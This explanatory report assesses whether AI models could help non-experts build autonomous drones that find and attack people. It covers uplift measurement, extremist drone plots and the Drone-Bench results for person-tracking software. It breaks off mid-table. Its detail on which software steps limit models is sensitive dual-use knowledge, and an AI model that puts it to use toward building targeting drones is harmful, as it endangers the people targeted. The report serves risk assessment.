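# AI assistance and autonomous drones: could non-experts build them to cause harm?

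## Who the threat model is about and what AI help would change

Some AI safety researchers and security analysts worry that AI models could give people without robotics training enough help to build a drone that finds and attacks a person or a facility on its own. This is a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and what would have to be true for the route to work. The AI models are mostly large language models, which answer questions and write software in chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas of misuse that the company, which makes Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Whether non-experts could build a working weapon is a separate question that depends on several facts, and people often treat evidence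 for one of them as evidence for all.

### Terms

Uplift means how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other help already available, such as web search, manuals and forums. If a chatbot repeats what a hobbyist forum explains equally well, its answer may look alarming, but the uplift is close to zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift in harmful tasks as a ratio:

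U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with a model, and H is the performance of people with only conventional tools. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If people score zero without the model and above zero with it, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a wholly new ability, which they think warrants the highest level of scrutiny. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues make the same comparison in biology, between novices with a language model and novices with only the internet.

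Any report of the ratio U should include the raw success rates. If one non-expert in a hundred succeeds at a task unaided and five in a hundred succeed with a model, U is 5. U is also 5 if fifteen in a hundred succeed unaided and seventy-five in a hundred succeed with a model, but the two situations call for very different responses.

A non-expert actor is a person or small group without training in robotics, electronics or flight software, regardless of their intelligence, money or determination. This definition excludes many of the groups that appear in reports on drone warfare, such as insurgent armies with their own drone workshops, because they have that training.

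An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries out its task without a person steering it, but autonomy comes in degrees. According to *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an undated essay in the Carnegie AI safety newsletter, AI-equipped drones in Ukraine take over in the last moments of an attack, after a human operator has marked the target. The threat model concerns drones that carry out the whole task, including the search for the target, which would be a considerable step beyond that. Reports of drones that fly only the final stretch by themselves therefore do not show that a beginner could build a fully autonomous one.

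### The chain of claims

For the threat model to describe a real danger, five claims must all hold for the same person or group:

1. They intend to harm someone or to damage a facility.
2. They lack the skill to make an autonomous drone and would not get it from other sources.
3. An AI model gives them that skill.
4. They obtain the hardware.
5. They carry out the attack before anyone stops them.

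*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses a shorter version of the same scheme, in which a threat poses real danger only when intent, capability and opportunity are all present. Help from a language model mostly affects capability.

It is useful to write the chain as probabilities. Let *i* be the chance that a given person intends such an attack, *s* the chance that someone with that intent acquires the skill, *h* the chance that they then obtain the hardware, and *c* the chance that they then succeed before anyone stops them. The risk from that person is *i* × *s* × *h* × *c*. If access to a model raises the skill term from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the risk that the model adds is:

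*i* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *h* × *c*

A large gain in skill therefore adds little risk where hardware is hard to get or the police usually intervene in time, while a small gain can matter if many people have the intent. If people could already acquire the skill elsewhere, *s*₀ is high and the AI model changes little, however dangerous the activity is. The formula is only a way to organize the argument, because any number put into it would be very uncertain for events this rare.

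The terms also affect one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that members of terrorist organisations are not usually elite scientists or engineers, and that extensive experimentation exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration by intelligence services. A beginner whose software needs many trials is therefore more likely to be discovered at a later step.

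Building an autonomous drone has traditionally required at least four kinds of expertise that a non-expert may lack. The first is assembling the aircraft and its electronics by hand. The second is flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and takes it where it should go. The third is machine vision, software that interprets camera images so the drone can recognise what it is looking for. The fourth is testing, which means flying the drone, seeing what goes wrong and working out why.

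A language model could help most with flight software and machine vision, because both are code. It can explain assembly but cannot do it, and a beginner may overlook a mistake that an experienced builder would notice. It can help interpret test results, but someone still has to fly the aircraft and report accurately what happened. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between software, which models can write, and access to materials and manufacturing equipment, which remains an important constraint for now.

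Even for software, published solutions to many of the problems involved complicate the comparison between AI help and existing help. Anthropic notes that known methods exist for every sub-task in Drone-Bench, Andon Labs' benchmark for software that finds and follows a person. The sub-tasks must all succeed, and the difficulty lies in choosing among the methods, adapting them to the situation and making them work together. A language model might do much of this work, whereas a search engine does little of it. If models give non-experts uplift in this field, it would most likely come from help with this work.

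### Drones that people already pilot

The uplift from AI has to be measured against what people do without it, and armed groups without a state's resources have used drones for years. ACLED, an organisation that collects data on political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025, and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. ACLED dates the steep rise from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and attributes it to groups gaining access to technology once reserved for states and adapting ordinary commercial drones. Crediting language models with the whole trend would therefore greatly overstate their effect.

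Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025), in *On the Horizon*, describe long plateaus and short bursts of change in terrorist groups' use of drones. From the 1990s to 2014, most groups could see the potential of drones, but technical and logistical limits held them back. The groups that made progress, Hezbollah and later Hamas, had help from Iran. Islamic State overcame these limits without a state sponsor in the mid-2010s, because affordable commercial drones had removed much of the technical barrier and because it had a central organisation, a supply network and territory in which to experiment. From 2018 to 2024, other groups largely copied its methods.

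This history gives the threat model some support. Twice, groups became much more capable after gaining outside expertise, either from a sponsor or built into a product, and a language model could in principle be another source. But Islamic State also had manpower, money and land, which a chatbot does not provide. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage forecast that advances in AI and autonomous systems will set off a new burst of change among extremist groups.

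Myanmar shows how far people can get with ordinary sources of help. Since the February 2021 coup, it has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by non-state armed groups. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread to commercial components, open-source knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing lessons, and improvised production. Any fair measurement of AI uplift should count this kind of help as available without AI.

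Conflict zones differ from the setting that the threat model mostly has in mind, which is a person or a small cell in a country at peace. Paterson and Khalil deal with that setting directly. They find that the number of violent extremist plots involving drones has risen sharply over the past five years, and they set out a record of warning signs:

- In 2011, US authorities arrested a man who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with drones.
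- In 2022, the FBI warned that it was tracking several domestic plots to weaponise drones.
- In 2023, British police arrested a PhD student who was building drones for Islamic State.
- In 2024, US authorities stopped two separate plots, one against a Pride parade in Phoenix and one against a power station in Nashville.
- In late 2025, Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials, and police in Queensland arrested seven people in a counter-terrorism operation in which they found an armed drone.

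The brief also covers failed assassination attempts on political leaders in Venezuela in 2018 and Iraq in 2021, and many drone incursions at airports and military sites that have no clear link to extremism. Those incursions show how common drones have become, but they provide little evidence about whether extremists can build better ones.

This is good evidence of intent, the first link in the chain, but weaker evidence for the other links. Paterson and Khalil support their claim of a rise with a list of cases rather than a yearly count, and they know only about cases that the authorities discovered or that ended in an attack. They describe none of the plots as depending on an autonomous drone or on advice from a language model. They concede that domestic extremists' attempts have so far fallen short and that these extremists will not be able to replicate battlefield-grade capabilities, but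 they warn against treating past failure as a limit on ambition.

The brief calls for action, but its treatment of AI is cautious. It says that AI features in modern drones reduce the skill an operator needs, but these features are built into a product and help a person pilot it. Developing one's own autonomous navigation still requires advanced coding ability, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test, so the brief regards 3D printing as the easier route for domestic extremists who want to modify a drone. The published brief does not examine whether language models have begun to supply the coding ability, and the threat model depends on the answer.

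Dass (2026) similarly writes in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* that lone actors and small cells increasingly try to use commercial drones, and that easy procurement and instructional material from terrorist groups have lowered the technical barriers. If so, a non-expert in 2026 has more help, even without AI, than one in 2015 had. A study that compared AI users with people who had no help at all would therefore overstate uplift.

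### Who would gain most

The argument that small groups gain most rests on the scarcity of expertise. A state can hire engineers, so a model that writes flight software saves it time and money. A group that has no engineer and cannot recruit one gains a capability it could not otherwise have had. CSIS considers one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorist organisations to be that less-trained people can do things once reserved for experts. Anthropic likewise argues that the expertise to write guidance software has been scarce and expensive, and that more groups will be able to develop their own precise weapons as models remove this bottleneck. The view has reached the general press. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports analysts as saying that the jihadist movement could not now mount an operation as sophisticated as that of 11 September 2001, but that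 advanced technologies pose equally dangerous threats.

AI help may not benefit complete beginners first. A trained engineer knows what to ask a model and recognises a wrong answer, whereas a beginner may accept code that cannot work. The first to benefit may therefore be groups with some technical ability, such as the better-organised groups in ACLED's count, so "more groups" in Anthropic's sentence does not necessarily mean non-experts.

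Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, summarise the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", which holds that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use and available off the shelf. A chatbot fits that description well, but a home-made autonomous drone does not, at least while its maker has to assemble and test it, and a person bent on violence might well settle for something simpler.

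The Carnegie essay reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who benefits. Cheap drones are commonly said to have "democratised" warfare by letting weaker forces hit stronger ones, and the essay argues that language models could reverse this. Today's drones use narrow AI to interpret images and help with navigation. The essay predicts that a later generation will carry a language model, which would plan the mission and direct those narrower systems, so that one person could command many drones in ordinary language.

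According to the essay, putting small language models on drones would shift military power back to the United States and China, even though the models are cheap enough for weaker powers to use too. An onboard model is only as good as the information it receives about the battlefield, and the two superpowers have satellites, aircraft, intelligence agencies and systems to combine what these collect. Maven, the American military's data system, drew on 179 live feeds in 2024. Other powers largely lack anything comparable.

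This is plausible as an argument about war between states, though the essay describes a possible future and offers no test of such a drone. It does not refute the case for small groups, which concerns a different use of AI. That case is about a model that helps a person write software before the flight, while the essay is about an onboard model that makes decisions during the mission. Both arguments could be right, with language models making crude autonomous drones easier for many actors to build while the most capable drones remain with states. The need for data also depends on the target. An army hunting moving forces across a front needs a constant supply of intelligence, while someone threatening a fixed, publicly known facility needs much less.

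AI also makes expertise in intelligence work easier to obtain. Anthropic expects this to help individuals and small groups who could not previously do such work, and also to help well-resourced actors exploit data they already hold but have lacked the staff to use. The first effect weakens the Carnegie essay's argument and the second supports it. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Three different risks

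Public discussion often runs together three risks that need different evidence.

One effect of AI help is that skilled people work faster, which is what "uplift" commonly means in studies of productivity. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines one form of uplift as the time a set of tasks took before AI divided by the time the same tasks take with AI. A weapons engineer who finishes three weeks' work in one has an uplift of 3 but has gained no new ability. Researchers quoted in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* see AI at present mainly as a way to make existing tactics more efficient, and less as a source of new weapons. Faster work by capable groups may well be the more serious danger in the near term. Still, a documented case of an experienced developer using a chatbot for drone software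 does not show that a non-expert could have done the same.

The threat model in this report is about AI giving unskilled people abilities they didn't have before. The best evidence would be an experiment that gives some non-experts a model and others only the usual resources. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, usually stops once such output appears. It is then still unknown whether a user could have put the output to use or found it by web search.

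Another risk is that models control a drone themselves, either through software they have written or by giving commands during flight. This risk exists even when the people involved are skilled and mean no harm. Anthropic expects that once models reliably match teams of people and AI on tasks like those in Drone-Bench, operators will come under pressure to treat human oversight as a burden. For non-expert actors, the score a model achieves alone is useful but indirect evidence. It shows how much of the work the model could take over under test conditions. If a model could one day do all the software work reliably and without help, the user's programming skill would no longer matter, and the remaining obstacles would be the physical ones and the chance of being caught.

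## Why success at each step does not mean a working drone

Most tests of AI models on drone software score one sub-task at a time, but a mission requires every sub-task to work in the same flight. The end-to-end completion rate, which is the share of attempts in which every sub-task succeeds in one continuous run, can be far lower than the score for any single step.

### The completion formula

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the chance of completing a task with *n* ordered steps as a product:

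P(task) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | Sₙ₋₁)

S₁ stands for success at the first step, and the vertical bar means "given that", so P(S₂ | S₁) is how often the second step succeeds in runs where the first succeeded.

In a hypothetical task with five steps, if each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one step's success rate falls to 20%, the task's success rate falls to 13%. Raising that step back to 90% returns the task's success rate to 59%.

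Someone who watches only the completion rate of the whole task can miss a lot of progress on its steps. If four steps each succeed 50% of the time and a fifth succeeds 20% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 1% of the time. Raising the first four to 90% brings the completion rate to only 13%. Raising the fifth to 90% as well then brings it to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. Anthropic gives this as a reason for scoring the sub-tasks of Drone-Bench separately, since one of them lags well behind the rest.

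Long tasks similarly magnify small changes in a model's error rate. To use invented numbers again, a model that makes a fatal error in 5% of steps completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time, while one that makes a fatal error in 1% of steps completes it about 61% of the time. Højmark and colleagues warn that such effects make the abilities of future models hard to predict.

The words "given that" in the formula matter because testers often start each step from a prepared state, as if the model had already done the earlier steps correctly. In a continuous run, the model works from its own earlier output, which may be good enough to pass but worse than the prepared version. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests from prepared states do not check whether the measured rates carry over to real use.

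Steps can also fail for a shared reason. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time when tested separately, the chance that all five succeed together is 59% if the steps are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the same runs fail at every step, or as low as 50% if the failures never coincide.

Experiments have found success rates both below and above what multiplying the rates for each step predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long. It managed 22.2%, apparently because it tended to persist in its errors. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas the same calculation gives about 34% for a model that starts at 76.3%.

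*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions and using tools, rarely recover from a first error. Their average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of published failures, agents that get most individual actions right still often fail the whole task.

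The product of the success rates for each step can also be too low. Højmark and colleagues ran agents on ten multi-step tasks, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each step. When they required correct answers at every step in a set order, the product matched the true completion rate, within its margin of error, on nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, the product was too low on seven of the ten. The formula allows for only one route to the goal, but an agent that finds another route may skip some of the steps. Anthropic describes all five Drone-Bench sub-tasks as necessary for its find-and-follow mission, but a different mission could require different steps.

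### Why a percentage of a baseline does not fit the formula

Drone-Bench reports scores as percentages of a baseline, which is the reference performance for comparing a model's result. These percentages are not probabilities, so multiplying them, as the formula does with success rates, produces a meaningless number.

Suppose the baseline software scores 50 points on some measure of quality and a model's software averages 40, or 80% of the baseline. The model's software might work every time but always be slightly worse than the baseline, or it might match the baseline four times out of five and fail completely the fifth time. The average score is the same either way. In the first case, the whole task may still succeed every time if the next step can tolerate slightly worse input, but it will never succeed if the next step can't. Unlike a probability, a score can also exceed 100% of the baseline.

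Anyone who wants probabilities has to estimate them separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The estimator assumes that a benchmark task is the hardest one a hypothetical model can solve consistently, then estimates the most plausible success rate for a particular kind of attacker at a particular step of an attack, along with a minimum and a maximum. The estimator also takes into account how well such attackers already do. In this method, a difference between the benchmark task and the real step is a reason for more uncertainty, though not necessarily for a lower estimate. The result is still a judgement, but readers can examine its assumptions.

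### Best run and average run

A model can produce good software on one attempt and useless software on the next. The best run is the highest score over repeated attempts, and the average run is the mean score over the same attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so a tester who reports only the best of ten runs would usually report a success.

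Ten runs also leave the true success rate very uncertain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a pass rate alone does not show how precise an estimate of the true rate it is. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Models often fail when they repeat a task they can solve. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they ran 15 models five times on every task in two sets, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, even as accuracy rose. On Drone-Bench, performance on average runs trails performance on the best runs by about six months.

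This gap matters more when a failed attempt is harder to recover from. A failed simulation uses up some computing time, but a failed test flight may destroy the aircraft, and each replacement takes money and time. A person with one drone will therefore get a result closer to the average run than to the best of ten.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse how the chance of success depends on how much progress a failure erases. In a hypothetical task of four steps, each with a 10% success rate, only one full trial in 10,000 succeeds if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the task takes about 40 attempts on average, ten for each step. In general, for a task of *k* steps with a small success rate *p* at each, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*ᵏ when failure erases everything, and (*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*! when it erases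 nothing.

A record of failures is less reassuring if an agent keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step test in which a model fails all ten attempts at each step. If each failure erases all progress, that record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Progress is mostly kept when writing software, because the parts that work stay written. A low completion rate in single runs therefore does not rule out that a patient user could complete the task piece by piece.

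But users can keep their progress only if they know which parts work, and they can benefit from the best run only if they can identify it. Someone who receives ten versions of a program, one of them good, and chooses at random is back to a 10% chance of success. A non-expert may discover that a part is faulty only in flight, or may keep building on it.

### Why failures are hard for a non-expert to diagnose

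Errors are hard to trace partly because they often become visible far from their origin. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which reviews research on failures of AI agents, gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that surfaces only when later steps fail their tests. In Anthropic's flight of a real drone with software from Claude Fable 5, errors in the first sub-task compounded in the next two. A beginner would see a navigation failure and naturally look for the fault in the navigation code.

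Software can also be wrong without reporting an error. For example, a program may run smoothly while giving a drone the wrong position. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that an agent can fail silently and produce wrong or unsafe output. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts of writing software by describing it to a model, also reports code suggestions that look plausible but fail when run or introduce bugs.

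Even with a complete record of the work, a user may not be able to find the cause of a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) observes that a record can contain hundreds of steps, only one of which introduced the decisive error, and that finding it may require substantial domain expertise. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), none of the three automated methods tested identified the exact step more than about 26% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user would still need some way to check their answers.

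Even professional evaluators can misjudge which ability is missing when they look only at the final result. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a model that seemed poor at using something it was supposed to obtain earlier in a task. Checks at intermediate points showed that in most failed runs the model had never obtained it.

A beginner might try to catch errors by asking the model whether its work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such answers are. They had three models attempt 100 software-repair tasks, then asked the same models to review the work and estimate the chance that it was correct. During the review, the models had access to the code but not the test results.

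| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Comparing predictions from different models did not help much. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before any work began, whether an attempt would succeed, all three gave the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

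Developers have since replaced these models, and the problem may be shrinking. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their actual success noticeably better. They also measured whether a model is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, a difference that a user needs to choose between versions of a program. This measure had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

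*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study by Chou and colleagues of livestreamed coding sessions, in which non-professionals struggled to debug code that a model had written. One of them pasted 31 consecutive error messages back into the model. Livestreams are not a controlled experiment, and these users had error messages to work from, which someone building a drone may not always have. Of the 13 experienced developers observed in the 2025 paper, nine carefully reviewed every change the model made. Rabanser and colleagues regard this kind of review as the reason coding assistants are useful despite being unreliable, and it is the part of the work non-experts are least able to do.

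A small test from early 2026 showed the same difficulty in drone software. An aerospace engineer who works on autonomy software gave Claude and other models four drone-related tasks, including writing code to estimate a drone's position. The logs showed that Claude 4.5 models got most of the relevant concepts right but often made one or two crucial mistakes in the code and failed to find them. Claude 4.6 models did clearly better. The engineer reported that Claude improved from 20% to 60% across the four tasks in three months.

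These scores come from a private benchmark that ran in software, with no real aircraft. The benchmark gave partial credit, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that six in ten attempts fully succeeded. The engineer also ran the most expensive task only once per model. He thought the models lacked coherence over long stretches of work more than any particular knowledge, and that someone without prior knowledge would find the remaining failures tricky to debug.

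He nevertheless doubted that help for non-experts was the main danger, partly because he thought a sufficiently motivated person could have written such software in 2022. If he is right, AI gives modest help to someone willing to spend months learning. It would give more help to someone unwilling to do that, but that person would also be the least likely to notice the one or two mistakes that make the code fail.

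## Benchmark tests of software that finds and follows a person

In July 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, reported on Project Pilot, which tested whether AI models could write software that lets a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. This task is close to the central scenario in the threat model, and the project included flights of a real drone. Andon Labs describes Drone-Bench as independent but based on Project Pilot in *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, the forum post that announced the benchmark.

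Drone-Bench is different from Holder's *DroneBench*, the private benchmark on which an aerospace engineer saw Claude improve from 20% to 60% in three months. None of Holder's four tasks involved finding a person.

### The task and its baseline

The Drone-Bench mission starts from video of the office and a photograph of the target. The drone has to fly between rooms without hitting anything, find the person, stay with them, and find them again if they leave the camera's view. Anthropic chose this task because it resembles aerial surveillance, which has legitimate uses such as search and rescue but is also open to abuse by governments and private individuals. Andon Labs divided it into five sub-tasks:

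- **Reconstruct:** turn video of the office into a map of its obstacles.
- **Localize:** work out from the camera's view where the drone is on the map.
- **Navigate:** plan a route between rooms and fly it.
- **Detect:** find the target person in the drone's video.
- **Follow:** keep that person in view, at a steady distance, as they move.

Andon Labs reproduced each sub-task in software so that a model could attempt it many times without anyone setting up a physical drone. Before any model began, people had already broken the mission into parts, specified what each program should do, and built the simulations. A non-expert with a chatbot would have to do this work too, or get the model to do it, and Drone-Bench does not measure whether they could.

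For the baseline, Andon Labs' staff worked with coding agents to write a reference program for each sub-task. They then combined the five programs and completed the whole mission with a real drone. A model completes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as the reference program. Anthropic says it let people use AI because software engineers now routinely do so, and a baseline from people working alone would be out of date.

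Anthropic describes the baseline as what AI experts who are not full-time roboticists can achieve with a realistic set of modern tools. It lies between the least an unaided person could do and the most a concerted effort could achieve. A model that exceeds the baseline may therefore not match a drone engineer, and one that falls short might still greatly help a person who can correct its mistakes.

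The baseline also cannot give a figure for uplift, because Andon Labs compared models working alone with skilled people who had AI help.

### Results in simulation

Andon Labs tested 15 models: eight from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Google. The oldest was GPT-4o, and the newest included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs ran all the tests, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, so it could not train its models on the tasks. But Anthropic advised on the design and published results in which its own model came first. None of the models was open-weight, so the results do not show how well models that anyone can download would do.

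Newer models generally did better on every sub-task. They did best on Detect and Follow and worst on Reconstruct and Localize. By mid-2026, the best runs had reached the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks. The best result on the fifth, Reconstruct, was about 47% of the baseline.

Fable 5 did worse on average, reaching the baseline on only three sub-tasks over ten simulations. So another sub-task besides Reconstruct remained unreliable, probably Localize, since models found those two hardest.

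Fable 5's average performance roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the beginning of 2026, about six months earlier. If that lag continued, a model would first complete the whole mission in an isolated run about six months before models could do it consistently. The lag may not be a reliable warning period, because it comes from one benchmark and a small number of model releases.

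### The flight into a wall

Anthropic also reports that when Fable 5's software flew the real drone, it detected and followed a person noticeably better than the reference software did. But it could not fly the drone from one room to another, and it once flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

The crash happened in the third sub-task, but it resulted from an error in the map, which the first sub-task builds. Localize estimates the drone's position by placing it on the map, so an error in the map makes that estimate unreliable too. Navigate then plans a route using both the map and the estimated position. If the map shows a gap that isn't there, the software treats it as a way through, and nothing triggers it to slow down or turn back.

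In simulation, the best runs had reached the baseline on both Localize and Navigate. The flight results probably differed because the benchmark starts each sub-task from a correct prepared state, whereas in flight both sub-tasks had to use the model's own faulty map.

Detect and Follow could work well on the same drone because they do not use the map. So by mid-2026, a model could write software that slowly followed a person indoors if the person was already in view, but it could not reliably write software to reach that person from another room.

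The real flights demonstrate that the person-following software can work on physical hardware, and they show one way in which navigation fails. Anthropic gives neither the number of flights nor a success rate, so the flights cannot show how often the software works or navigation fails.

### Would solving one step complete the mission?

Anthropic calls reconstruction the missing piece and expects that, once models can do it, end-to-end performance "will suddenly be within reach". The completion formula makes a sudden jump plausible, because one weak step can hide progress on all the others. The reference software also shows that five such programs are enough to complete the mission in that office.

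But the claim relies on the best runs. Fable 5's average run fell short on two sub-tasks, so solving reconstruction alone would still leave a weak step. The four best results may also come from different attempts, and Drone-Bench scores the programs separately, so its scores do not measure the work of combining them.

Matching the baseline on all five sub-tasks would also not guarantee that the mission succeeds. Anthropic shows the reference software completing the mission but does not report how often it does so. If, hypothetically, the reference software completed the mission in 60% of attempts, a model that exactly matched it would still fail in 40%.

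The drone flew slowly in one office with a limited number of people, and Andon Labs did not test it outdoors in large crowds. These conditions probably made the sub-tasks that models already pass easier, because following someone is easier at low speed and picking out a face is easier when few other people are present. In a more demanding place, Detect or Follow might become the weak step, even if reconstruction were solved. Anthropic regards the results as a real signal of where capabilities are heading, but thinks more realistic and varied experiments are needed to assess operational capability.

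Holder also expected rapid progress, based on separate tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on all four of his tasks. But he thought a Claude model of early 2026 was unlikely to be able to design a complete drone controller from start to finish, and he described his benchmark as in some sense the easiest possible version. He wanted harder, end-to-end tests on real hardware.

Holder also found that models did relatively worse at drone control than at ordinary software. He wrote a reference solution for each task, and most took him an hour or two. He thought METR's measurements of general software work would predict a success rate closer to 80% for tasks of that length, but he observed 60%. He suspected that the models' training data included little drone-control code, because most of it is in restricted company archives. Forecasts based on general coding tests may therefore be somewhat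 too high for drone control.

Anthropic's inference is reasonable if it means that some attempts would succeed in the office where Andon Labs ran its tests. The tests provide much less evidence about how reliable the software would be or how it would perform elsewhere.

### Scores from newer models

Later results suggest the gap has narrowed but do not show whether it has closed. World Journal's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language article based on a report by the news site SFGATE, gives scores above 90% for two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The human-written software did only slightly better.

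The meaning of "above 90%" depends on how Andon Labs calculated it. If the overall score is a simple average of the five sub-tasks, each capped at 100%, four sub-tasks at 100% and Reconstruct at 47% would give 89%. A model could then pass 90% overall with a Reconstruct score only slightly above 50%. If both models instead scored above 90% on each sub-task, Reconstruct, the weak step, would be nearly solved. World Journal does not give separate scores or report that either model completed the whole mission on a real drone.

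The article also describes a promotional video that opens with a request to ChatGPT to find a man and follow him. A drone then recognises the man, follows him from room to room and fires a small mock munition at him. The reference software had already completed the find-and-follow mission, so a video like this does not show that a model wrote all the code. World Journal does not identify the software that flew the drone.

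According to World Journal, Andon Labs wants to show what people with limited programming experience can do with AI models. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says that the company does not make autonomous weapons and wants the public and policymakers to know what AI can already do. Some critics doubt this motive and call it a misleading diversion. The published tests do not support a claim about inexperienced people, because the models worked alone and AI experts built the reference software.

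In the forum discussion, a member of the Andon Labs team accepted that such evaluations can help people with bad intentions as well as good ones, but thought it was better to know what models can do. The same person was more worried about losing control of AI than about people misusing it, and a test of models working alone is the right test for that concern.

### Models that steer the drone themselves

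A reader of the Andon Labs announcement thought the five-step structure was too rigid compared with how a person would look for someone in a room. Andon Labs replied that the alternative was to let the model choose each movement, such as a short flight forward or a turn. It had found this much too slow for following anyone, and said models were "really bad at this".

The two approaches test different abilities. In one, a model writes the flight software before take-off, and the finished program then flies the drone. In the other, a model steers the drone during the flight, repeatedly choosing the next action from camera images. The steering model does not have to write a program, but every slow or mistaken decision affects the flight immediately.

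Early results for steering were poor. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on searching a simulated forest and a simulated city for targets such as fires, people and particular vehicles. In the easier tasks, the target was in the camera's view from the start, though it might be too far away to recognise, and the model had ten moves to reach it. The three strongest models succeeded in about 40% of attempts. In the city, the best of them succeeded in 41.5% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for untrained people.

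On a harder set of tasks that required a long, systematic search, people still succeeded in 60.8% of attempts, but the three models' success rates fell to between 3.5% and 6.5%. Pardyl and colleagues attribute the failures to models detecting things that were not there, misinterpreting the situation and planning badly. Extra training on short searches in the forest raised a small open-weight model's success rate there from 6% to 57%, but its success rate on the harder tasks remained at zero.

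The strongest models in FlySearch were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old, so their success rates no longer indicate what models can do. FlySearch is still useful because, unlike Drone-Bench, it compares models with untrained people. However, those people worked without a model, so FlySearch does not measure uplift either.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on the DroneCATS benchmark. At each step, the model receives an image from the drone's camera and chooses to fly towards a point, turn, pause to think, or declare that it has arrived. The targets include vehicles, furniture and people. They may be in view or hidden at the start, and still or moving. An attempt succeeds if the model declares arrival when the drone is close to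 the target and has it in view.

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in the main simulation, with a success rate of 64% across all tasks. GPT-5 reached 55% and Claude Opus 5 46%. The open-weight models ranged from 39% for the largest to 0% for the two smallest. Park and colleagues then flew five models on a small commercial drone indoors.

| Model | Simulation, still target | Simulation, moving target | Real drone, still target | Real drone, moving target |
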